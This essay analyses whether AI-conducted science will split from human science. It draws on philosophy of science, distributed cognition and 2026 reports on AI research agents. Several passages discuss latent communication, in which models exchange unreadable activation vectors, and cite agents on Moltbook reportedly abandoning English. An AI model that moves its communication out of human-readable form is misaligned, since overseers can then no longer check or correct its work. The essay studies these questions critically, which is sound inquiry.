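# Whether AI-driven science will diverge from human science or remain shareable with it

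## What it would mean for AI science to separate from human science

AI science is research in which artificial intelligence systems do part of the work of scientists, including proposing hypotheses, designing and running experiments, analysing data and proving theorems. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, sorts these systems into overlapping classes. Assistants help with single activities under close human direction. Agentic systems plan and carry out long chains of computational work. Self-driving laboratories choose and run physical experiments within a set domain. An "AI Scientist" in King's sense combines all of this in a cycle of forming, testing and revising theories. As machines take over more of that cycle, it becomes less obvious that their results will remain part of one science that people share. A second body of knowledge that only machines can use might develop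 alongside it.

This matters because people check, contest and use scientific results, which requires some understanding of what a result is and why anyone should believe it. Suppose a machine recommends a drug, the drug works in trials, and nobody can explain why. Doctors can prescribe it, but they cannot predict in which patients it should fail, and critics who suspect a flaw in the reasoning cannot examine it. Krenn and Champion (2026), in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, ask whether people could verify and safely validate discoveries whose ideas they do not genuinely understand. They also warn that artificial scientists might leave whole regions of possible research unexplored because of biases hidden in their design, and that people who could not follow the work would struggle to notice the gap.

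### Equations, weights and activations

Weather forecasting shows the two forms scientific knowledge can take. A traditional forecast starts from the equations of fluid flow, which relate the pressure, temperature, density and motion of the air. Anyone can look them up, dispute a term or derive a new consequence. They are an external representation, meaning a record outside any mind or model that others can inspect, as are papers, diagrams, datasets, programs and formal proofs. Nobody can solve these equations exactly for the real atmosphere, so a computer uses them to calculate the state of the air a few minutes from now, then a few minutes after that, and so on through the week. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* describes this step-by-step method as a way to handle differential equations that have no analytic solution.

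A neural network can forecast the weather without using the equations of physics. Training on decades of past weather adjusts millions of numbers, called weights, until the network can turn today's weather map into a good approximation of tomorrow's. The weights then hold whatever the network has learned about moving air. They are an internal representation, which is a pattern of numbers in a model, or of activity in a brain, that encodes knowledge. A laboratory can publish the weights so that anybody can run the model, but the file is a very long list of decimals in which no entry stands for a cold front, so a meteorologist can't pick out a line and dispute it.

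AI systems can do research in a form that people can read. Adam, a robot that King and his colleagues built to study yeast genes, stored its background knowledge and competing hypotheses in formal logic. The deep networks behind the best-known recent successes often predict accurately, as King puts it, without the explicit symbolic theories that scientists have traditionally favoured.

A network's weights stay fixed once training ends. Its activations are the numbers it computes for each input, so data from a calm day and a stormy day produce different activations. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds the results and a constant b, and passes the sum through a simple function f. For two inputs, the activation is a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b). With inputs 2 and 1, weights 0.5 and −0.3, and b = 0.1, the sum is 0.8. If f replaces negative numbers with zero, the activation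 is also 0.8. Thousands of units do this side by side, and their activations form a list, or vector, that feeds the next layer.

Language models, the systems behind chatbots and most research agents, take in and produce tokens, which are pieces of text, often words or parts of words, numbered in a fixed vocabulary. The model converts the incoming tokens into vectors of activations, transforms these layer by layer, and ends with a score for every token in the vocabulary. The software uses the scores to pick one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The text is an external representation, and the activations that produced it are internal. Engineers can also connect two models so that activations pass between them without being turned into text. This is called latent communication.

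### Understanding and opacity

Neither form by itself determines whether people understand something. Carl Hempel, who helped clarify what a scientific explanation is, thought philosophers could ignore understanding as a psychological by-product of science. The philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks disagreed, and in 2005 proposed a criterion that observers can apply to what scientists do, whatever the scientists feel. Krenn, Pollice and colleagues (2022), in *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence*, state it in two parts. People can understand a phenomenon if there is an intelligible theory of it. A theory is intelligible to scientists, in a given context, if they can recognise its qualitatively characteristic consequences "without performing exact calculations".

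Weather is again a useful example, though not de Regt and Dieks's own. Meteorologists define a quantity called potential vorticity, Q = (ω·∇θ)/ρ, where ω is the spin of the air, ∇θ measures how stably the air is layered, and ρ is its density. Without heating or friction, a parcel of air keeps the same Q as it moves. If a column of air is stretched vertically, its layering weakens, so its spin must increase, as CIRA's *Potential Vorticity* explains with a diagram of two cylinders. A forecaster who knows this can predict the increase without running a computer model. A forecaster with a neural network and no theory would have to perform the exact calculation by running the network on the stretched column.

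In his later book, de Regt also required the explanation to rest on an intelligible theory, fit the evidence and be consistent with itself. He stressed that intelligibility is not an intrinsic property of a theory. *Technological Understanding* (2025) develops this point, arguing that scientific communities can differ both in their standards and in the understanding they achieve. *Understanding Biology in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) notes that, on de Regt's account, a tool such as a good visualisation can add to understanding independently of any explanation it provides. So "nobody understands this" is always a statement about a group of people with the training and tools they have at the time.

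The criterion has limits that bear on AI. In *Understanding, explanation, and intelligibility*, a review of de Regt's book, Lawler points out that de Regt offers the criterion only as a sufficient condition. A theory might fail it and still be intelligible in some other way, so if physicists cannot foresee how a machine-made design will behave, that is evidence, but not proof, that they do not understand it. Lawler also asks how many people need access to an explanation before a community can claim to understand, and whether one would be enough. De Regt's account leaves this open, and the answer matters a good deal for a result that only three specialists in the world can follow. Krenn and Champion add that the criterion's phrase about exact calculation is hard to apply to an AI algorithm, which is a bigger problem for judging whether machines understand than for judging whether people do.

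Opacity is a separate matter, though writers on AI often conflate the two. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2008) calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if she does not then know all the elements of it that are relevant to knowing whether its result holds. It is essentially opaque to her if, given the kind of being she is, she could never know them all. Humphreys was writing about ordinary simulations, which run too fast and through too many steps for any person or group to reproduce in practice. He traces this situation to the 1940s, when scientists first ran such methods on electronic computers.

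An equation-based weather forecast is therefore opaque in Humphreys's strong sense, yet forecasters have relied on such forecasts for decades and still understand the weather. They cannot follow the arithmetic, but they know the equations behind it and what those equations imply about a stretched column of air. Roman Frigg and Julian Reiss had made a similar point about pendulums. The motion of a double pendulum can be solved only numerically, but its equation relates to the world just as a simple pendulum's does. Humphreys replied that applying a theory involves more than interpreting its terms, and that science now has "superior, non-human, epistemic authorities" whose work people must somehow evaluate. Both points can be true, because an opaque process can make a result harder to check without making the theory behind it harder to understand.

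### Four kinds of separation

People who predict that AI science will separate from human science may mean any of four things, which differ greatly in how much people would lose.

The mildest kind of separation is the unfamiliar finding, which people would not have looked for but can understand once it is stated. Krenn and colleagues describe a computer search for the crystal structures of ammonia under high pressure. The search found a stable arrangement of alternating NH₂ and NH₄ layers rather than a dense phase of NH₃. The researchers recognised this as spontaneous ionisation, a process common in acid-base chemistry, and chemists now use the principle in high-pressure work without running a simulation. In 2017, Krenn's programs found a new way to entangle photons, and the physicists worked out the principle behind that too, though Krenn and Champion say that understanding such a solution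 usually takes weeks. People lose nothing in these cases, because they can still understand the result. A result looks bizarre at first when it differs from what readers expected, which is no reason to think they will fail to understand it.

A scientific finding can be verified without being understood. It is verified if somebody has checked that it is correct by a method the field accepts, and understood if members of the human community can also explain, defend, contest and build on it. Krenn worked with the physicists Yehonathan Drori and Rana Adhikari on AI-generated designs for gravitational-wave detectors, which pick up minute distortions of space from colliding stars and black holes. The system produced more than a dozen designs that are, at least in theory, more sensitive than those that hundreds of researchers had developed over two or three decades. The physicists could compute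 each design's behaviour by hand and with software, but after half a year of analysis they still could not explain why the designs worked. Some of the machine-written mathematical proofs released in 2026 raise the same difficulty. One proposal would label results as verified or as understood so that readers can tell which they have.

The detector case is good evidence that a result can be correct without being understood, though the check covers calculated sensitivity, not the performance of a working instrument, and half a year is a short time in the development of a theory. The case is no evidence of a worse separation. A physicist can read each design as easily as any other blueprint, test it, build it and look for errors in it, but she cannot yet apply the idea behind it to a different instrument.

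An unreadable finding is one that a system holds or passes on only in a form people cannot read, though a translation may exist. AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, comes close. More than 200 million of its predictions are in a public database, and a biologist can compare any of them with an experiment. But whatever regularities the network uses to get from a protein's sequence to its shape are in its weights, which people cannot read directly. Krenn and colleagues called AlphaFold an oracle for this reason in 2022, and said that it did not directly provide new scientific understanding but might help people reach some. (The weights may also hold only a patchwork of correlations with no general principle, in which case there is less to translate than the success of the predictions suggests.) Latent communication would be another source of unreadable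 findings, since one model could then act on something another had found without either of them writing it down. People could still test what such systems predict or build, but could not examine the grounds for it.

An old example from physics suggests that a result people can't read can still be translated into terms they understand. Humphreys quotes Steven Weinberg on a computer that follows every molecule in a glass of water. The output would be a mountain of tape, and Weinberg asks how anyone would find vorticity, turbulence, entropy or temperature in it. Yet physicists have those concepts and can use them to describe the water in a few lines. A short translation of the tape therefore exists, though a reader who began with the tape alone might never have found it.

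A finding is untranslatable if no statement of it exists that people could learn to use. There is no confirmed example, but one can imagine a regularity in the weather that relates ten thousand measurements and becomes inaccurate whenever it is simplified. Somebody could print it out, but no forecaster could learn to reason with it. Krenn and Champion argue that people look for simplified models because their memory and speed are limited, and that a system with different resources might build models beyond human capacity. Humphreys raises a similar possibility, starting from Kant's view that the human mind organises experience under built-in categories. If other kinds of mind could have other categories, it is an open question how far people could understand them.

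To show that a finding can never be translated into terms humans understand, someone would need an argument that no better concept, diagram or teacher could ever succeed. Failed attempts at translation show only that humans can't understand the finding yet. Examples of the other three kinds of separation don't amount to such an argument either, however many there are.

### How much research AI systems do in late 2026

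Anthropic says that its Claude model "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. That share is for August 2026 and was under 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* "Leads" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. This is level four on a scale from the research group Epoch AI, whose top level, five, is full autonomy. Anthropic reports no measured area at level five, but more than 90% of the work is at level three or above, where AI at least collaborates. About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the company's busiest internal platform. Claude has also become more capable. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of agentic research, Anthropic reports a score of 52.6% for its September model,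 Claude Fable 5.1, against 24.7% for Fable 5, according to R&D World. Research has sped up less than these numbers might suggest. In its August risk report, which Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) summarised, the company said AI had made its research significantly faster, but it did not believe the work was moving twice as fast. All of this is Anthropic's own account, drawn partly from its Slack messages, and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that the company concedes that there is no standard method and that having AI systems rate AI work is risky. King's survey offers a check from outside the laboratories. It covers the sciences generally and finds that most systems still automate a single task. King did not audit Anthropic's numbers, but he is an enthusiast who thinks the field is ahead of schedule, so he has little motive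 to understate its progress.

These figures measure who does the work, not whether people can read it. An agent that finishes a task from a short prompt may still write ordinary code. Human review has already become the bottleneck as Claude writes more of Anthropic's code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Reviewers are short of time to read the code, though they could in principle understand it.

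## The case that AI systems will build a science people cannot read

Ted Chiang's *Catching Crumbs from the Table*, a one-page story published in *Nature* in June 2000, is an early picture of a science that people cannot read. It is written as an editorial in a future scientific journal. Genetic modification has produced metahumans, who are far more intelligent than ordinary people and release their research only by digital neural transfer, a medium that bypasses human language. Ordinary people get the results in translation. According to SuperSummary's guide, their journals are reduced to popularisation, and even the most brilliant human readers find the translations puzzling. Human scientists stop making discoveries and instead interpret those of the metahumans. Herche and Kern (2025), in *Scientists and Their Discoveries*, single out the story's question of what human scientists are for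 once research has moved beyond human comprehension.

The metahumans are altered people, not machines, but their science diverges from ordinary science in two ways that predictions about AI often fail to distinguish. The medium makes the findings unreadable to everyone else. The puzzling translations suggest that some findings may also be untranslatable, though nobody in the story can tell whether a better translator would have succeeded.

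Humphreys distinguished two scenarios on the route from present science to something like Chiang's. In the hybrid scenario, people deal with science that machines carry out at least in part. In the automated scenario, machines carry out all of it. Hybrid science has to balance what works for the computers against what works for the people who use the results. A weather model, for instance, stores the state of the air as numbers at many grid points, and software turns them into a map for a forecaster to read. In the automated scenario, nobody would need the map. Humphreys thought that philosophers could then ignore human cognitive abilities when they asked how science represents the world. He found this case more interesting, but expected hybrid science in the near term and confined his paper to it. His distinction provides a condition under which science could become unreadable, not a prediction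 that it will.

In *More-than-human science*, an essay for Aeon, the philosopher Brandon Boesch presents the automated scenario as one more step in a long trend. Scientists came to rely on microscopes, thermometers and Geiger counters to detect what they could not observe unaided. Katherine Johnson and other mathematicians did the calculations for the first American space flights, and less than a decade later computers did most of them for the lunar missions. Boesch asks readers to set aside their doubts about timing and suppose that artificial superintelligence is possible. Such systems might study questions that people have no motive to pursue, and might learn things that human brains cannot understand. Only the second kind of knowledge would be untranslatable, since findings on neglected questions would just be unfamiliar, and Boesch raises it only as a possibility in a thought experiment.

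In late 2026 science is still hybrid by Humphreys's definition, though people do less of the work. Jedlička (2026) says in *Quo Vadis?* that when teams of specialised agents do the research, the human role can shrink largely to setting the objective, prompting the system and supervising it. Whoever sets the objective still has to recognise when the system has met it, so they must be able to read at least part of the output. For some objectives, such as finding a molecule that kills a certain bacterium, they would need to read only one line.

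### Predictions, possibilities and recommendations

The boldest predictions come from the computational biologist Matthew Carter, in *The Legibility Problem* (2026). He uses the term for the risk that scientific knowledge generated by AI becomes incompatible with human understanding, and he expects this problem to define the next era of science. He distinguishes it from interpretability research, which studies what happens inside neural networks, because he is concerned with whether people will understand their output. Most research groups now use AI to confirm or extend human hypotheses, but Carter does not expect this to last. He thinks AI scientists will probably do better without human involvement.

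Carter is less definite about how much people will lose. He thinks some loss of legibility "may be inevitable" if AI is to make breakthroughs, but he treats legibility as a matter of degree. Patients have taken metformin for diabetes for more than 70 years, though nobody fully understands how it works. The chief risk he sees is that useful discoveries will be lost because AI produces more output than any human institution can sort through. That could happen even if every paper were in plain English, because there would be too few people to read them. Carter does not want to slow AI science down. He recommends repositories for AI findings, systems designed to explain discoveries rather than make them, and a "translation layer" between human and AI science. He also reports Boesch's view that human curiosity cannot be eradicated, so people would continue a parallel science of their own, and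 he says this is the instinct to build for. A translation layer is worth building only if translation is possible, so Carter's programme assumes that most AI discoveries can be translated for people, even if people cannot read them in their original form.

Zenil, Tegnér and colleagues (2023) also mix hopes with warnings in *The Future of Fundamental Science Led by Generative Closed-Loop Artificial Intelligence*. The group, which includes King, proposes a loop in which AI forms hypotheses, runs experiments and revises theories with little or no human instruction. They see the way people represent knowledge as a bottleneck, and welcome the possibility that AI will explore regions of science that human scientists may never reach. They accept that some of the methods they favour may produce results people cannot understand, or can check only with a great deal of computing, as with the proof of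 the four-colour theorem. But they also call for AI that discovers "new transparent representations", and suggest that one AI system could translate another's findings for people. They would decide case by case how much human understanding to require. Some of their technical judgements have dated. For example, they thought neural networks were unlikely to be useful for generating hypotheses, but King's 2026 survey describes several systems built on language models that generate them.

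Zenil has since led a second review. In the King's College London press release *AI could soon run science itself, researchers suggest* (2026), he predicts that AI systems will do science "without a scientist in the loop". He says they may explore hypotheses so far from human intuition that people never fully catch up, and compares this to discovering extraterrestrial intelligence. The press release uses the phrase "alien science" for models and discoveries that work in practice but that people find hard to understand. The researchers present this as a warning. They think the most realistic outcome, and the one they want, is collaboration between people and machines in which people guide the goals and judge the significance of the results.

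James Evans, a sociologist who co-wrote the 2023 paper, argues on the University of Chicago's *Are We Making AI Too Human* podcast that training AI to think like people narrows scientific exploration. He recommends deliberately building "cognitive aliens", AI systems that think differently from us. Such a system could still report its unfamiliar findings in ordinary language, so his proposal doesn't require a science that people can't read.

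King expects science to change profoundly but does not expect it to become unreadable. He predicts "a new form of science" in which thousands of AI scientists could work together on a single problem and investigate systems too complicated for unaided people. He wants them to use formal languages, such as logic, mathematics and computer programs, because natural language is too ambiguous for the unrestricted exchange of knowledge. He also wants each claim to carry a machine-readable record of its evidence, and human scientists to have interfaces for inspecting the reasoning and intervening.

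Of these writers, only Carter predicts a serious loss of legibility, and even he hopes to repair most of it. The case for separation depends more on four arguments than on who has endorsed it. If sound, these arguments would lead to different kinds of separation.

### Text as a narrow channel

Chiang's digital neural transfer has a counterpart in latent communication, in which language models pass each other vectors of activations instead of writing tokens. This could let them send far more at each step. Developers tend to adopt whatever makes a system work better, so AI systems that do research together will end up sharing their findings as vectors, which no person can read. Carter similarly expects AIs to communicate knowledge in ways optimised for other AIs, and he takes reports that agents on the social network Moltbook abandoned English as a hint of how this might begin.

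One token from a vocabulary of 100,000, for example, conveys at most log₂(100,000), or about 17 bits of information. A vector of 4,000 activations, stored at 16 bits each, can hold 64,000 bits, almost 4,000 times as much.

But a vector with room for more information does not necessarily carry more. A high-resolution scan of a typed page takes up far more storage than the words on it, yet a reader learns nothing more from the scan. Much of a vector might likewise be useless to the model that receives it, and only experiments can show whether AI systems gain by exchanging vectors. The form in which agents keep their results can also differ from the one they use while they work. Vectors might suit two agents who are halfway through a problem, but a community of thousands would still want statements that any member could check for consistency and combine with others by deduction. King prefers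 formal languages for this reason, which applies to machines as much as to people.

If the argument is sound, some findings will be unreadable. But it gives no reason to think they can't be translated, because somebody might learn to decode the vector or ask the receiving model to write down what it received.

### The Bitter Lesson and the chess analogy

The computer scientist Richard Sutton's 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" argues, in Carter's summary, that AI systems which fully exploit computation have repeatedly outperformed systems designed to reflect human knowledge and intuition. Carter argues that human concepts will hold AI back in science too, as they have in one field after another. On this view, researchers will want the systems that discover the most, so the leading AI systems in science will not rely on human concepts, and people will struggle to understand what these systems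 find.

Carter's main example is chess. Garry Kasparov lost to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997 by only 3½ games to 2½. In 2005 two amateurs using three ordinary computers won a tournament against grandmasters and supercomputers, and people began to call such partnerships "centaurs". Then in 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero taught itself chess in under four hours and beat every competitor. Carter says that a human partner added nothing after that, and he expects the centaur phase of science to end in the same way. But Zenil and colleagues wrote in 2023 that the strongest teams in freestyle chess, in which players may use computers, were still those that struck the right balance between human and computer.

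Even if Carter is right about chess, most science lacks the fixed rules and quick, certain scoring that let AlphaZero learn the game so fast. A program can play chess against itself millions of times, and the rules determine who won each game. If a game took a minute of computing and a clinical trial took three years, the program could play more than 1.5 million games in sequence before the trial produced one result. That result would also be uncertain, and critics could reasonably ask whether the investigators had measured the right thing.

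Carter expects a bigger separation in science than in chess because science is more open. A powerful scientific intelligence could change the concepts people use to describe the world, whereas an engine cannot change how the pieces move. A reader who replied to his essay on Asimov Press saw a problem for the analogy. A chess engine shows that it is better than you by beating you, but an AI that claims to understand the world in a way you could never comprehend may have no means of showing that it is right, or even that it is doing science. People defer to moves they can't explain because the engine wins, and they would have no comparable reason to defer to a theory that nobody could test.

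Some fields of science do have a clear measure of success, however. Another reader pointed out that checking an answer is often much easier than finding it, and gave the example of an AI that proposes a molecule to cure Alzheimer's disease. In protein folding, a competition held every two years compares predicted structures with ones determined by experiment. In 2020, AlphaFold 2 scored above 90 out of 100 for about two-thirds of the proteins. Zenil and colleagues observe that AI has succeeded mostly on problems like this, with a well-defined measure of performance and a history of steadily better attempts. Formal mathematics also resembles chess, because a program can check every step of a proof written in a language such as Lean. The Bitter Lesson has the best chance of holding in these fields, but even here it needs qualifying. Zenil and colleagues note that AlphaFold drew heavily on human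 knowledge of molecular biology, although most of its predictive power came from the system itself.

The Bitter Lesson is also about how systems find results, but Carter needs a conclusion about the results themselves. Chess engines choose some moves that no grandmaster can explain, but anyone who knows the rules can read them. Players study these moves, and Carter says that today's top grandmasters are stronger than any previous generation as a result. Physicists can likewise read the experimental set-ups that Krenn's programs have found, and laboratories have carried out many of them. If Sutton's lesson extends to science, people should expect more verified findings that they do not understand. The lesson does not imply that people would be unable to read those findings, even if the methods that produced them might be unreadable.

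### Concepts that change too quickly

Carter's other main argument is about speed and draws on the historian and philosopher Thomas Kuhn. Kuhn argued that revolutions interrupt long periods of normal science and replace a field's basic concepts, as germ theory, evolution and quantum mechanics did. He called the old and new frameworks incommensurable. People have usually needed a generation or more to move from one to the next. Carter thinks communities of AI agents could do it in years or months, in which case people would always be working with concepts the machines had already discarded.

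How bad this would be depends on whether people have to go through every revolution in turn. Suppose AI systems replaced a field's concepts every year, and people needed five years to learn a new set. Anyone who learned them in order would fall further behind each year, and after twenty years would have mastered four sets out of twenty. But chemistry students learn about oxygen without first mastering the phlogiston theory it replaced. A student who went straight to the newest concepts would finish five revisions out of date, and so would every later student. The delay would be a serious problem for a regulator who had to rule on current work, but it would not keep growing. The problem would be worse if people had to learn the earlier concepts to understand the newest ones, but Carter gives no reason to think they would.

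AI systems show little sign of producing revolutions at this rate. King finds that present systems rarely reconstruct their conceptual foundations, and that pipelines that automate a whole study, from idea to manuscript, have produced largely incremental insights. He traces the problem of how a machine could transform its own representational language to programs of the 1970s and 1980s, and considers it unsolved. Djajadikerta likewise argues in *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* that scaling up AI will not automatically lead to paradigm shifts. In biology, even agents that could develop new concepts overnight would have to wait for experiments, such as growing yeast, to learn whether those concepts were better. Carter's argument is more plausible in mathematics and computer science, where a community of agents can test an idea as fast as it can compute.

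If agents did start replacing concepts every few months, people would be unable to read the latest findings until they caught up, but speed alone would not make any finding impossible to translate.

### The limits of human minds

The last argument starts from the observation that people made science to fit themselves. Because their time and memory are limited, they write papers that a researcher can read in an afternoon, organize knowledge into disciplines that take a few years to learn, and use equations short enough to keep in mind. Machines do not share those limits, so a science conducted by and for machines would not need these forms and would abandon them.

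Disciplines are a good example of how human limits hold science back. In 1986 Don Swanson proposed a link between fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome, a circulatory disorder, by combining separate research on fish oil, blood viscosity and the syndrome. No publication had connected fish oil with the syndrome directly. King says such hypotheses can go unnoticed because nobody can read and integrate all the relevant papers. A machine that could read everything would not need disciplines to divide up the reading. Yet Swanson's result fits in a sentence, and any doctor could understand it. Machines that read more widely may turn up many more unfamiliar findings without producing one that people cannot read.

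The argument is stronger for equations. The Hodgkin–Huxley model of a nerve impulse has four variables. The FitzHugh–Nagumo model separates the fast changes from the slow ones and needs only two, which a student can plot against each other on paper. Zenil and colleagues cite it to show how a simpler model helps investigators see which variables matter most. A machine that could already identify those variables in the larger model might never derive the smaller one.

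The weak point in this case is the premise that short equations benefit only people. A machine that has to forecast a million storms also saves time if a short calculation can replace a long one. Wolfram argues in *Can AI Solve Science?* that some systems are computationally irreducible, which means that nobody can find out what they will do without carrying out a certain amount of computation. In his view, AI can't avoid that work, because its computations are at most as sophisticated as those of the system it is trying to predict. If he is right, machines have no short theory of these systems' behaviour that people are missing.

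That leaves the cases in between, where a shortcut exists but is too long for a person to keep in mind. A rule with 300 interacting terms might save a machine a lot of work but be useless to a forecaster. If the argument is sound, machines will keep such rules in forms that people cannot read. The argument is also the only one of the four that could establish that some findings are untranslatable, but it would have to assume that no new concept would ever let people break the rule into parts they could learn. That assumption would have to hold even though written notation already lets mathematicians work through calculations they could never do in their heads.

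## The case that shared records will keep science common

The opposite view also starts from the notation that lets mathematicians work through calculations too long to do in their heads. Scientists have always relied on equations, charts and instruments, which others can inspect and which remain after a scientist dies or loses interest. If AI systems depend on external representations for similar reasons, their findings will end up in records that people share.

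Karl Popper defended the philosophical core of this view in *Objective Knowledge* (1972). He imagined a disaster that destroys all machines and tools, along with everyone's memory of how to use them, but spares libraries and people's ability to learn from them. He thought civilisation might recover after much suffering, but that recovery would take thousands of years if the libraries were destroyed too. Popper held that a written theory exists independently of anyone's belief in it, so other people can criticise it without examining its author's mind.

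The sociologist Bruno Latour watched scientists at work in the Salk Institute in California. Much of the apparatus there turned rats and chemicals into what he called inscriptions, such as graphs and tables. Unlike a rat, an inscription stays the same when scientists carry it to another laboratory, and they can lay it beside other inscriptions to compare them.

### How a chart replaces a calculation

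Besides storing a result, a record can reduce how much people have to memorise. Zhang and Norman (1994), in *Representations in Distributed Cognitive Tasks*, showed this with versions of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which players move three objects of different sizes between three places. Players could move only one object at a time, take only the largest object from a place, and put it only where it would be the largest. In one version the objects were oranges on plates, and players had to memorise all three rules. In another they were full cups of coffee, and players had to memorise only the first rule, because they couldn't pull a cup out from under another and would have spilled the coffee by putting a small cup on a larger one.

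Eighteen students played both versions and an intermediate one that used rings on poles. They solved the coffee puzzle faster than the orange puzzle and with fewer errors, and nobody in any version broke a rule that the objects enforced. The cups also seem to have helped with strategy. Players got the smallest object to its destination first in 16 of the 18 coffee games but only 11 of the 18 orange games. Doing this reduces the puzzle to two objects.

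Zhang and Norman's more familiar example, that 73 × 27 is easier than LXXIII × XXVII, is less well supported. *Modeling ancient and modern arithmetic practices* (2008) broke addition and multiplication into elementary steps and found that Arabic and Roman numerals are computationally similar, with complicated trade-offs between the notation, the method and the resources available to the person.

Edwin Hutchins, an anthropologist and navigator, studied the records used on the bridges of US Navy ships. *Cognition in the Wild* (Hutchins 1995) treats the navigation team and its tools as one system that calculates the ship's position. Near land, the team usually fixes that position every three minutes. Two people on opposite sides of the ship sight three landmarks and report the compass bearing of each. A recorder logs the bearings and repeats them aloud, and a plotter draws each as a line on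 the chart. Two lines would cross at a point even if one bearing were wrong. With a third line the crossing becomes a triangle, and if the triangle is large, the plotter can see that somebody has made a mistake, though not who.

The plotter can also get the ship's speed from the chart with almost no arithmetic, because the three-minute interval between positions and the labels on the chart's yard scale replace the multiplication and division. Suppose the ship moves 1,500 yards between two successive positions. He spans the gap with dividers, holds them against the scale, reads 1500 and drops the last two zeros to get 15 knots. A knot is one nautical mile per hour, and the rule treats a nautical mile as 2,000 yards. A ship that covers d yards in three minutes covers 20d yards in an hour, so its speed is 20d/2,000 = d/100 knots. (A nautical mile is actually about 2,025 yards, so the true speed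 is 14.8 knots.)

James Hollan, Hutchins and David Kirsh generalised from such cases in *Distributed Cognition* (2000). They argued that people can use their physical surroundings both as extra memory and to reorganise a task around different mental processes. The philosophers of science Ronald Giere and Nancy Nersessian took up the idea. Giere described physics laboratories as distributed systems of people, detectors and computers, and Nersessian studied biomedical engineers who reason with physical models, such as a loop of tubing that pushes fluid past artificial blood vessels. The theory remains unfinished, and Hutchins later conceded that his book gave a "profoundly incomplete answer" to how cognition arises from people's interaction with their surroundings.

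Machines may not gain as much from external records as people do. Zhang and Norman suggest that memorised rules used up working memory that players needed for planning, and an AI system that can take in hundreds of pages at once has less need of external aids. But Kirsh (2010), in *Thinking with external representations*, describes benefits that have little to do with saving memory. The choreographer William Forsythe explained torsion by drawing a three-dimensional shape over a video of his own body. Once the lines were on the screen, viewers could measure them, return to them later, and ask about one corner knowing that everyone else had the same corner in mind. Several machines working on one problem would also have to be sure that they were referring to the same thing, so their need for records would come mainly from having to work with one another.

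The same studies suggest that shared records may not keep people informed. When asked after the game, few of Zhang and Norman's players could state the rules that the cups enforced. Hutchins (2007) notes that virtually all ship navigators can use the three-minute rule, but few know why it works.

### Criticism and replication

A model might discover that a compound slows yeast growth. If the discovery exists only in the model's activations, it is lost when the run ends. If training has put it into the weights, it lasts as long as someone keeps the model and can run it. Other researchers could then ask the model about the compound, but they couldn't find the step in its reasoning that they wanted to dispute. To repeat the experiment, they would need the yeast strain, dose, temperature and measurements recorded outside the model, which its developer might replace within months.

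In *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery*, Jimenez, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) suggest how journals could secure such a record. A paper that used AI agents would come with a structured, machine-readable account of what the agents did and a pipeline anyone could rerun. Jimenez and colleagues say that journals currently rely on authors to disclose their use of AI and cannot enforce this. So the need for criticism gives scientists a reason to demand good records, but they do not yet get them reliably.

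A stronger version of the argument is that understanding is itself something people do together. In *What Understanding Means in AI-Laden Astronomy*, Ting, Curtis-Trudel and Yao (2026) favour an account in which understanding a system means being able to characterise it, to communicate its features so that others can reconstruct them in their own minds, and, where possible, to control it. A finding that nobody could communicate would not count as understood on this account, but a machine could still use it. The account also doesn't require the others to be human. A thousand AI systems that checked one another's work could meet the communication condition without people, though they too would need records that outlasted their authors.

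### Common formats for different systems

AI systems from different developers can't read one another's activations, just as human scientists can't read one another's neurons. An engineer could shuffle the units in a layer, moving each unit's weights along with it, and the network would compute exactly what it did before. A layer of ten units has 10!, or more than 3.6 million, equivalent orderings. A vector that means "storm" in one model would therefore be meaningless in another, even if both had learned the same thing about the weather. Separately trained models also differ in much more than the order of their units.

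Engineers can train a translator between two models, but the number of translators needed grows quickly as models are added. If each of 50 models had to read the vectors of the other 49, they would need 50 × 49 = 2,450 translators. With a common format, each model would need one translator for writing and one for reading, or 100 in all. The advantage grows as developers release new models, because each new model has to learn only the common format. It could also read the findings of models that no longer run.

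In *Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles*, Friston, Ramstead and colleagues (2024) recommend that developers deliberately optimise AI systems for "shareability". They point out that these systems mostly learn to divide up the world from scratch and cannot share their knowledge fluidly. They illustrate shareability with six people feeling their way around a dark room. One reports a tail, others report legs and a trunk, and the group soon agrees that the room contains an elephant. This works because everyone already has the concepts of a tail, a leg and a trunk, and words for them. Friston and colleagues want AI systems to have a similar stock of shared concepts, and expect people to participate in the resulting network.

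Their proposed shared medium is less reassuring to people who hope to read it. They call vectors the universal language of AI, though they think vectors may be only a base medium, like sound, on which a higher-level language has yet to develop. They can imagine a system externalising a whole vector directly, without first turning it into words. Their own protocol would send vectors of sufficient statistics, the numbers that summarise a probability distribution, such as the mean and variance of a bell curve. But each message would also have to identify its sender and the shared variable it was about. These labels matter more to human readers than whether the message consists of numbers or words. Any chemist can read a vector labelled "temperature of reactor 3" with a mean of 21.4 and a variance of 0.2, but none can read a list of 4,000 unlabelled activations.

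The proposal is mostly a plan, and its roadmap lists the final stage of shared intelligence as aspirational. Friston and colleagues work with VERSES, a company that develops AI on the principles they recommend. They mention one exception, the spread of fine-tuned copies of one large model, which weakens the argument that different systems will need a common format. Copies of a model can read one another's activations far more easily than unrelated models can. If the thousands of agents inside a laboratory all ran on the same model, they would have little need for a common format until they had to communicate with outsiders.

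### Language as the common format

Human language is the obvious candidate for a common format, because all of today's language models have learned from it. Jimenez and colleagues offer a conditional argument that it may also be enough for much of science. Systems trained almost entirely on text and symbols already make sophisticated inferences, although many cognitive scientists and philosophers have assumed that robust reasoning requires an internal model of objects and causes, and that language comes afterwards to report the results. If these systems go on to derive new results and find inconsistencies in existing theories, that would suggest that language represents the world well enough for many kinds of reasoning. Jimenez and colleagues compare this with flight, which engineers achieved with fixed wings after centuries of attempts to copy the flapping of birds.

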